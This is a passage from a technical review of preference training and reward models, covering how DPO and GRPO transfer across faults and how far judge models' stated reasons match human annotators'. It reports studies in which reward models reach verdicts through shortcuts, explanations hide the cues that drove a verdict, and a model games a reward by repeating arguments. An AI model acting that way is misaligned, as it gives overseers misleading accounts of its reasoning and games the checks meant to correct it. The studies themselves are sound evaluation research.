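|---|---|---|---|
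| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.5 → 39.3 | 27.8 → 30.9 | 43.4 → 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0 → 60.2 | 46.8 → 56.5 | 59.4 → 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.0 → 52.5 | 50.1 → 53.9 | 73.1 → 78.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 38.9 → 55.0 | 28.1 → 25.8 | 67.6 → 62.9 |

Changing the bad responses while keeping the good ones the same raised Llama's truthfulness score by 16.1 points. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the quality of rejected responses moved the same benchmark by only 3.6 points, although the two experiments used different models and losses.

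The comparison in the table does not isolate the type of error, because the rewritten responses also had a different author and stayed closer to the good answers. Rao and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, using rewrites that targeted no particular error, rewrites that injected one type of error, and rewrites that mixed types. They report that results varied with the type of error. Injecting the most common types helped on related tasks, and mixing types produced broader gains.

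This is the best evidence here that the kind of fault in a rejected response affects what a model learns, but it has two weaknesses. First, the categories overlap, since a wrong fact could count as either a correctness error or a hallucination, and none covers tone or ignored instructions. Second, training against one kind of error did not always make a model better at avoiding it. Llama, for example, became worse at reasoning and maths after training against faulty logic and calculations.

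### The same fault in new languages and domains

Preference training often transfers when the fault stays the same and only its setting changes. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, training only on Lee and colleagues' English pairs reduced toxicity across 17 languages. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

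The researchers trace this to neurons that both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. Training on English made these neurons less active for the other languages too. But the researchers contrast their results with earlier work on refusing malicious instructions, where safety training transferred poorly even to Chinese. Transfer across languages may therefore depend on the kind of failure, perhaps because toxic words have closer counterparts in other languages than the signs of a malicious request do.

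In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied how well preference tuning generalizes to new domains. In one test, they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summarizing news articles. An automated judge compared the models' summaries with human ones.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
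|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| After SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| After SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| After SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

DPO added 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, so nearly three-quarters of its improvement transferred. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, had a smaller gap between Reddit and news because it scored much lower than DPO on Reddit and almost the same on news. These results cast doubt on the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues draw from the gaps, that DPO over-specialises and GRPO does not.

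Karouzos and colleagues also trained on answers from a forum for engineers and tested on questions about cooking. With an ordinary judge, Llama's win rate on cooking was 61.5% after SFT and DPO, about the same as before any training. With a judge that penalised answers in the wrong style for the forum, it was 57.6%. When a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roast turkey, the DPO-trained model explained that they absorb fat and keep the meat from burning, but barely mentioned flavour. The model had applied the engineers' style to cooking, though it may not have learned anything about the quality of their answers.

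### From one fault to another

Transfer between faults is harder to interpret, because a model that had learned only to avoid bad responses in general would also show it.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether safety training on one kind of harm transfers to another. They trained models on pairs of responses about cybercrime, labelled by which response was safer, and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag. The DPO and KTO runs in the table had no SFT stage.

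| Model and training | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, before training | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, DPO | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, KTO | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.4% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and GRPO | 43.9% | 39.5% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their SFT results that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not transfer to requests involving violence. Their preference training results look more encouraging. OLMo improved on violence by 9.9 points with DPO and 28.3 with KTO. Llama improved little on violence with GRPO, but it improved just as little on cybercrime, so there was hardly any improvement to transfer.

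Still, both kinds of harm belong to the same broader type of failure, unsafe advice. A model that refused every request would also score 100% on both tests, so showing that a model had learned why responses were rejected would require testing it on harmless requests too.

In one case, DPO made a safe model less safe. Karouzos and colleagues first trained OLMo to imitate a stronger model's responses to requests about violence, which raised its safety scores to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. They then ran DPO with the stronger model's outputs as the chosen responses, and the scores fell to 74.5% and 63.1%. Llama kept its high scores under the same procedure. OLMo's decline resembles the fall in refusals in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and a shift of probability towards unseen responses could explain both.

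*PAIR* (2026) tests transfer between error types more explicitly, though it does not train on preference pairs. It trains a reward model to tell clean records of an AI agent's work from records that contain an error. The four error types include misuse of tools and reliance on outdated memory. The researchers trained part of the model on three types and tested it on the fourth. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random clean record above a random faulty one. AUROC was at most 0.025 lower than with training on all four types, and at most 0.032 lower when two types were left out. Two of the test sets had only 22 and 10 negative examples.

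This is strong transfer, but *PAIR* attributes it to attention patterns that the error types share, not to the content of the errors. If so, the model detected errors without having to identify their type, which would explain why it passes the test of transfer and why it might fail the test of separation.

A better test would use two faults that need opposite corrections, because making the model more cautious in general cannot fix both. Yin, Sha and colleagues (*The Reasoning Trap*, 2025) built such a dataset for a model that calls external tools, such as a program that looks up the weather. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response admitted this and the rejected one invented a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response used it and the rejected one refused to answer.

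They applied DPO to ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that reinforcement learning had made better at using tools but also much more likely to invent them.

| Model | Hallucinations with no tool | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
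| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced hallucination much more than an explicit instruction did, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model became more cautious even when it had the right tool. If it had fully learned to distinguish having the right tool from not having it, it should have stopped inventing tools without getting worse at ordinary tasks.

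The figures also fit a simpler explanation. DPO may have moved the model partway back towards its earlier behaviour without teaching it much about when a tool is available. It reversed about 62% of the increase in hallucination that reinforcement learning had caused, and about 48% of the improvement in tool use. Counting how often the model refused to use a tool it did have, before and after DPO, would help show whether the second half of the dataset had any effect.

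## Whether reward models choose correctly for the right reasons

Most of the reward models described so far output only a score, which doesn't explain why a response was rejected. A generative reward model writes a critique of both responses before it picks one. Researchers can compare its stated reasons with those of human annotators, both before and after the model is trained. This tests naming, the ability to say why a response lost.

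### Training on the verdict alone

The model receives a prompt x and two responses, y_A and y_B. It writes a critique c and then a verdict l, so the probability of its whole output is

P(c, l | x, y_A, y_B) = P(c | x, y_A, y_B) · P(l | x, y_A, y_B, c)

Most training datasets for these models contain ordinary preference pairs, with no human critiques. Developers typically train on them with GRPO. The model writes several critiques of the same pair, and each earns a reward R of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

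Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

The training step applies Aᵢ to every token of critique i. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of the citation pair and six reach the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so Aᵢ is +0.58 for each of the six and −1.73 for each of the other two. If the reason given in one of the six is that the cited article does not exist, and the reason given in another is that the chosen response is shorter, training reinforces both critiques equally.

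### Guessing between two answers

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset of chat, coding, science and multilingual questions whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. They counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments overlapped too little with the annotators'. By this measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On a set of maths problems, by contrast, the models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

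They attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. Suppose a model finds a valid reason for half of the questions, always answers those correctly, and picks at random on the rest.

| Possible answers | Correct answers overall | Share of correct answers that were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

A correct answer multiplies the odds that the model had a valid reason by the number of options. This is strong evidence when a maths problem has a thousand plausible answers, but a correct choice in a preference pair only doubles the odds. Developers of maths models often remove or rewrite true/false questions for this reason, but a comparison of two responses has only two possible winners.

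Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two generative reward models that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3. RRM-32B chose correctly on 74.7% of pairs, but gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 74.1% and 40.0%. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques. If that is also true here, RRM-32B lacked a sound reason on 69% of pairs and still chose correctly on 64% of those. Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 53% of the pairs where it lacked a sound reason, close to the 50% expected from guessing. RRM-32B must therefore have had some other information about which response was preferred. It may have used a spurious feature such as formatting, or a good reason that it did not state or that the reference explanation lacked.

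Training on verdicts should discourage guesses more than shortcuts. A guess earns an average reward of 0.5 and a verdict based on a sound reason earns nearly 1, so over many pairs, training should favour sound reasons over guesses. But a shortcut that predicts the labels almost as well as careful checking earns almost as much, so training puts little pressure on the model to stop using it.

### Measuring agreement with human reasons

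Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a finer measure called rationale consistency. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break the annotators' comments into separate, specific criticisms. After filtering, each pair had between three and seven, with an average of 4.4. The model under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another language model scores how well each human reason matches one of the model's reasons, from 0 to 1. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. The score is

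RC = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / nₖ

where N is the number of pairs, nₖ is the number of human reasons for pair k, and Sₖ is the highest total score that any such matching achieves.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators made four criticisms: response A left out the game's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, and response B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred B, as the annotators had. O3 checked the lengths, identified the missing name and matched three of the four criticisms, for a score of 75%. O3-mini matched none and scored zero. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

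The researchers tested 19 models, and even the best reached only about 40%. O3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. The researchers call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model hides its real aims, but the results show only that models can reach the annotators' verdicts without giving the annotators' reasons.

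### How training changes the stated reasons

The most relevant results compare the same model before and after preference training. Binghai Wang and colleagues trained some reward models on verdicts alone and others on both verdicts and reasons. Lai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, measuring the share of correct verdicts that had unsound reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
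|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Stated reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

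Training on binary verdicts taught the models to agree with annotators more often, but in most of these comparisons it made them worse at naming the annotators' reasons. In the last row, it made little difference to the reasons they gave.

Before training, the model mostly cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. After training on verdicts, it wrote more remarks like "the code has a logical error" or "Response B is more detailed". The reward for verdicts rose almost identically whether or not the researchers also rewarded reasons, but the quality of the reasons diverged. They conclude that the model had replaced careful checking with easier cues that earned nearly the same reward. This fits the first view, that training reinforces whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones. It does not show that the model lost the ability to check, since it may only have stopped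 writing its checks down.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Binghai Wang and colleagues reward a model for its reasons as well as its verdict by multiplying two scores. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict gets no reward even if the reasons are good. The second is average precision, which depends on how many human reasons the model matches and how early the matches appear in its list. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the first and third items on the model's list each match one. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches were the third and fifth items instead, the score would be (1/3 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.18.

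The added reward also improved accuracy on two benchmarks for reward models.

| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

They then used the larger reward models to train a chat model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it scored 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only reward model and 69.1% when trained with the other. On difficult general prompts, it scored 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

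Zongqi Wang and colleagues use a simpler reward. A correct verdict receives 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments match those in a human critique closely enough. Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the reward for the others. They kept updating this model during training because the critiques it scored kept changing. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques did worse than using no bonus.

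A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with the full method averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, against 61.6% when training rewarded only verdicts. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The difference was larger between chat models trained with these reward models. Averaged over four automated judges, the chat model trained with the full-method reward model won 52.3% of comparisons, and the one trained with the verdict-only reward model won 39.4%. The full-method chat model's answers were also shorter, so a preference for length does not explain the result.

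A later comparison is less encouraging. In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reran both methods on a set of 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. They also tested their own method, in which a helper model learns from the human critiques to write a checklist for any pair. A critique earns a bonus of up to 0.5 for covering the points on the checklist correctly. If all eight attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, the model gets another try with the checklist in view. These are average accuracies on seven benchmarks:

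| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither earlier method clearly beat training on verdicts. Rationale consistency could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, a fifth of the data, so matching the verdict-only result might count in its favour. The similarity-based method had all 60,000 pairs and gained almost nothing over verdict-only training.

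Li and colleagues also tested their method with only the bonus for good reasons removed. Gemma's average accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the share of its correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. Across these papers, rewarding good reasons improved the reasons fairly consistently, but its effect on accuracy depended on the method.

Lai and colleagues found that a reward model's reasons mattered more than its accuracy when it was used to train another model. They trained the same chat model once with RRM-32B and once with Qwen3-14B, which had nearly equal accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chat model's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Across their reward models, the correlation between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the chat model's later performance was 0.37, and it rose to 0.95 when they counted a verdict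 as correct only if its reasons were also sound. The comparison included only a handful of reward models, several of them variants of the same two, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Problems with the reference reasons

All of these measures treat the annotators' comments as the right answer, but annotators don't list every fault, so a model can find a real fault and get no credit for it. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claimed that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator noted that Hurd's first name was actually Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this remark as extraneous when it turned the comments into a list of reasons. When GPT-5 was later tested itself, it criticised a response for overlooking Douglas Hurd, a point that was no longer on the list.

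Because the lists are incomplete, a score of 40% is hard to interpret, especially without knowing how well one annotator's reasons would match another's. This matters less when comparing models, since all of them are scored against the same lists. But the rise from 25% to 37% may partly come from training on reasons by this dataset's annotators, in its format of short, specific criticisms. On creative writing, where different annotators wrote the reasons, training on reasons raised the score by only 1.4 points over the original model. Training on verdicts lowered it by 7 points, and avoiding that drop was the main benefit of training on reasons there.

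The matching also depends on another language model. Binghai Wang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second matcher and got nearly identical scores, but two matchers can share the same errors. Zongqi Wang and colleagues checked GPT-5 mini, the matcher used in training, against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. It was right about 42 of them, or 86%, but with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Without seeing the human critiques, it was right only 49% of the time, so its accuracy depended heavily on having them.

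The measured rate of unsound reasoning depends heavily on the reference used to check it. On HelpSteer3, Zongqi Wang's group found that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques, while Lai and colleagues found 12.4%. Lai's group had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' comments into a single reference explanation and then judge whether each model's reasons agreed with it. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of any model they tested, with unsound reasons behind 5.6% of its correct verdicts. It may be the best judge, but its reasons were also compared with explanations in its own words.

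Models can also exploit these measures. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of human arguments its critique covered, it learned to write too many arguments. In longer runs with other versions of the reward, it repeated the same argument over and over. Average precision has a similar weakness, because adding weak reasons to the end of a list never lowers the score.

### Whether the critique drives the choice

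Even a critique that matches the human reasons perfectly may not explain the model's verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects exactly the features of the texts that determined the judge model's ranking. Researchers can't directly observe which features those are, so they add an irrelevant cue without changing the texts and check whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

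Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran such a test on six language models. They labelled one response in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first response 71 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, and its explanations didn't mention dates either. Some models did mention the dates. Qwen3-235B referred to them in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but in only 5% on creative writing. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier reported the same pattern, in which cues changed verdicts but were missing from the explanations.

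These experiments prompted general models to act as judges and required them to give the verdict before the reason. A reward model that writes its critique first could use it in choosing, but it may already favour one response and write a critique to fit. The self-reports of trained preferences discussed earlier have the same weakness. Passing the test with planted cues wouldn't show that a judge chooses for the right reasons either, because it could ignore the dates and still decide by length.

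When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, it learned to list reasons that matched the human ones but then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict solves this problem because the model then needs both good reasons and a correct verdict, but the verdict still doesn't have to depend on the reasons. To test whether it does, researchers could delete the sentence about the invented article from a critique of the citation pair, let the model continue from the edited text, and see whether it still chooses the same response.

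## What happens when the reason or the failure type is added

If preference pairs already taught a model why each response lost, adding the reasons to the same pairs should change little. A large improvement would suggest that the pairs had left something out. But other things usually change along with the reasons. The model may train on more text, a stronger model may have written that text, or the feedback may apply to every word instead of once per response.

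### Training a model to explain its pairs

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a rationale to each pair in two public datasets, explaining why one response was better. Language models wrote the rationales. In most of the experiments, the author was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the same model that then trained on them. The method, rationale-DPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

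L = −log σ( r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) ) − γ log π(r | x, y⁺ ≻ y⁻)

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second is SFT on the rationale r, which trains the model to write the explanation from the prompt, both responses and which one was preferred. The constant γ sets the weight of the second term and was 2 in the main experiments.

The two terms affect each other only through the model's parameters. For the citation pair, the second term raises the probability of the explanation "the article does not exist", but the first term still doesn't identify which words were at fault. Learning to explain improves the model's answers only if explaining and answering use the same internal features. As written, the loss also puts far more weight on the explanation, with a weight of 2 on each rationale token, compared with β · w, or about 0.038, on each response token in the earlier worked example.

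The researchers trained on up to 12,000 pairs from each dataset, and GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 512 test prompts. On Orca, a set of instruction-following pairs, DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the SFT model 60% of the time. Rationale-DPO needed about 3,000, and with more data its win rate passed 66%.

| | DPO | Rationale-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average output length, trained on Orca | 2,021 | 364 |
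| Average output length, trained on UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions), trained on Orca | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| TriviaQA, trained on UltraFeedback | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The drop in length could instead explain the win rates. GPT-4o was told to judge which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", and many of the rationales described brevity as a strength, so a model that learned only to be brief would have done well. But length can't explain everything, because on AlpacaEval 2, rationale-DPO again did better than DPO with both models tested, even though the average lengths of the two methods' answers differed by less than 1%.

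The improvement might also have come from training on any extra text. To test whether the rationales' content mattered, Just and colleagues shuffled them among the pairs. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the correct rationales. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. The content clearly matters, but these controls train a model to write irrelevant or false things about the text it is given, which could damage it in ways unrelated to preferences. A fairer control would be accurate text of the same length that does not explain the choice, such as a summary of the two responses.

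It is also unclear whether the models learned what was wrong with each rejected response. General rationales, which gave a high-level reason, worked faster than detailed ones that pointed to particular parts of the responses. Just and colleagues suggest that general rationales share themes, such as clarity and directness, that carry over easily between pairs. With another model, Zephyr-7B, general rationales won 55% to 58% of comparisons against DPO, while detailed ones won only 48% to 51%. This looks more like learning a few recurring qualities than learning the faults of each response. The experiments measured overall quality, so we can't tell from them whether the model became better at distinguishing types of failure, such as an invented citation and a sneering tone.

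Still, Mistral generated its own rationales, so it could already produce useful explanations when given the preference label. If the second view were fully right, ordinary DPO would have drawn on that ability, and adding the rationales would have helped little.

### A theorem about a different model

Just and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of rationales. Let Z be the choice in each pair, S the prompt and the two responses, and R the rationale. The theorem bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. With n pairs, the bounds are

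with rationales: √( (2s²/n) · ( I(θ;Z) + δ + η₁ ) )

without rationales: √( (2s²/n) · ( I(θ;Z) + I(θ;S|Z) ) )

Here s measures how widely the loss varies, and I(θ;Z) is the information that the trained weights θ contain about the choices. I(θ;S|Z) is the information they contain about the texts beyond the choices, including irrelevant details. The theorem assumes that rationales replace most of this second term with two small quantities, δ and η₁. δ limits the information the weights still take from the texts, and η₁ limits the information a rationale contains beyond the choice.

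The theorem doesn't describe Rationale-DPO. In the theorem, the model reads the rationale and predicts the choice, which is easy because an explanation of why the first response is better states which response was chosen. Rationale-DPO trains the model to write the rationale after seeing the choice, and a deployed model has no rationale to read.

A small η₁ also excludes rationales that name the failure type, which matter most here. If four failure types are equally common, naming the right one adds two bits of information beyond the choice. The proof applies the limit to the whole dataset, so η₁ must be at least 2n bits, or about 1.39n in the natural units of the formula. The n cancels, and the bound never falls below about 1.67s, however many pairs the developers collect. This weak upper bound does not mean that such rationales are useless, but the theorem guarantees a benefit only when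 rationales add little information beyond which response won.

### Written feedback in reinforcement learning

More recent work trains models on written criticism of their own attempts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques from the far larger Qwen3-235B. During training, the smaller model answers, receives a critique, and tries again. It has no critic at test time, so the training helps only if it improves the model's first answers.

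One of their methods has the same form as rationale-DPO. It extends the ordinary reinforcement learning objective with a term that rewards the learner for predicting the critique. The other method, self-distillation, trains the learner to give its revised answer straight away, without seeing the critique. The table shows the accuracy of first answers. Its second column is for ordinary training in which the learner could read the critiques before its second attempt.

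| Task | Reward only | Critique readable in training | Predicting the critique | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 88.0% | 80.2% |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Shortest path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 90.5% | 83.0% |
| MATH500, trained on one maths dataset | 52.6% | 52.3% | 56.7% | 54.8% |

On two of the three puzzles, letting the model read the critiques did not improve its first answers, but making it learn from them more than doubled its accuracy. The gains in maths were much smaller.

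As a control, Song and colleagues also replaced each critique in the self-distillation method with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect on the previous answer. The model then did worse on both the logic puzzles and maths, so written critiques helped more than binary verdicts even with the same training method. The critic was about thirty times the learner's size, though, and a critique that points out an arithmetic error may give away part of the solution as well as explain the failure.

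Their theoretical account gives another reason not to apply these results directly to preference pairs. A reward for correct answers teaches little when correct answers are rare. At a success rate of ε, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. Before training, Llama solved 5.8% of the logic puzzles and 0.1% of the matrix puzzles, which works out to roughly 17 and 1,000 attempts. Critiques provide information even when an attempt fails. But every preference pair already has a winner, so DPO does not have this particular problem.

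Song and colleagues also argue that, even when the model succeeds, the reward may change its internal representation in only a few directions, whereas predicting critiques can change others. They prove this for a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of attempts, assuming that the critiques cover the directions the reward misses. A critic that always complained about length would not satisfy that assumption.

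*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids the larger critic. Its method shows the model feedback, such as runtime errors that explain why a program failed, and then uses that same model as its own teacher. The method also beat its baselines when the environment returned only a score and successful attempts served as implicit feedback on failed ones. A good answer placed next to a bad one can thus partly substitute for an explanation, which is also the hope behind minimal revisions.

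*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the score and trains a policy conditioned on the feedback, so the comment is part of the input instead of a target to predict. This keeps the two judgments in a comment such as "accurate but rude" separate, where a single reward would merge them.

### The same pairs with and without human reasons

The closest comparison for preference pairs comes from *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, in which Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judge models on the same HelpSteer3 pairs with and without the annotators' one- or two-sentence rationales. The judge trained without rationales was rewarded only for correct verdicts. To train with rationales, they used the same model as both student and teacher but gave the rationale only to the teacher. Training then moved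 the student's prediction for each next token towards the teacher's.

The words a judge uses to name its criteria make up 0.4% of its text but account for 11.1% of the training signal. In one example, an annotator had called a response "difficult to read". The student spread its probability across several criteria, while the teacher put almost all of its probability on "Readability". Giving the teacher a rationale from a different pair lowered the average similarity between its criteria and the annotator's from 0.713 to 0.647. The teacher's criteria therefore depended on the particular reason, but only modestly.

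A refined version of the method trains only on the 30% of positions where the rationale did least to make the teacher more certain. The idea is to preserve several suitable criteria instead of teaching the judge one fixed phrase. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Verdicts only | Rationales, all positions | Rationales, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
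| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Precise instructions (RewardBench 2) | 42.5% | 40.6% | 48.8% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

On average, the plain version was no better than training on verdicts. It scored almost seven points higher on factuality, but about five lower on safety and six lower on maths. Hong and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of judgement involved. In maths, the criterion is known to be correctness, and the difficulty lies in checking it. In chat, the judge also has to work out which criterion matters, and the label alone gives little information about that. If this explanation is right, binary labels leave out more of the reason when several qualities compete.

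This account explains the losses on safety less well, and they did not appear on RM-Bench, where safety accuracy was slightly higher with rationales. The results are also hard to interpret because adding rationales changed both the information the judges learned from and the way they learned. The verdict-only judge received one reward for a whole critique, while the other judges received guidance at every token. A teacher given only the correct verdict would separate the two effects, but the main comparisons do not include one.

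The methods in the previous section that reward judges for good critiques also had mixed effects on accuracy. Adding reasons to the same pairs helps in some areas, but nothing here suggests that it greatly improves a judge.

### Labels for the type of failure

Categorical feedback replaces the free text with a label or a set of scores. Fine-grained RLHF is the best-known early version. Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2023, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. For long answers to questions, annotators marked where each error occurred and what kind it was, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three groups of errors. One covered irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, one covered false or unverifiable claims, and one covered missing information. The reward at token t is

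R(t) = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t)

where k runs over the error groups and wₖ is the weight that the developer gives to each. Take the rejected response in the citation pair. In ordinary RLHF, a single low score arrives after the last word. Here, the reward model for false claims can give its penalty at the end of the sentence with the invented article and leave the accurate summary alone. The language model still receives only numbers, but their position tells it where the fault was. Developers can also change the weights to make the model more careful about one kind of error than another.

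Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, put the reason into the loss of the reward model. Besides asking which of two items a person prefers, they ask which features are better:

L = (1 − κ) · L_pair + κ · L_features

L_pair is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the overall choice. L_features applies the same loss to each feature separately, and κ balances the two. People also say which features mattered, and the method treats every other feature as irrelevant. It then creates new pairs by swapping the irrelevant features and keeping the label.

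Suppose the sneer in the rudeness pair adds ten words. On the two features "contains a sneer" and "length in tens of words", chosen minus rejected is (−1, −1), so the first update penalises both equally. If the annotator says that only the tone mattered, the method adds a second pair with the lengths swapped and a difference of (−1, +1). The average is now (−1, 0), so the update penalises only the sneer. The stated reason has made it possible to single out the fault, as the third view requires.

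In simulations of choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than overall choices alone. These were simple settings in which the reward was a weighted sum of listed features. With real text, nobody can swap the length of two answers without rewriting them. The method would also teach a model to ignore any real fault the annotator didn't mention, and the HelpSteer3 comments show that annotators leave faults out.

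Other developers use failure types only to build the preference pairs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, trained models that interpret images to work through a series of safety checks before answering. They made the rejected responses in 18,654 pairs by deliberately introducing errors. Some responses left out an essential check or used the wrong one, and others used the right checks but reasoned badly. The loss is standard DPO, so the model never receives the error type. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* checks each requirement separately but likewise uses the results only to build cleaner pairs.

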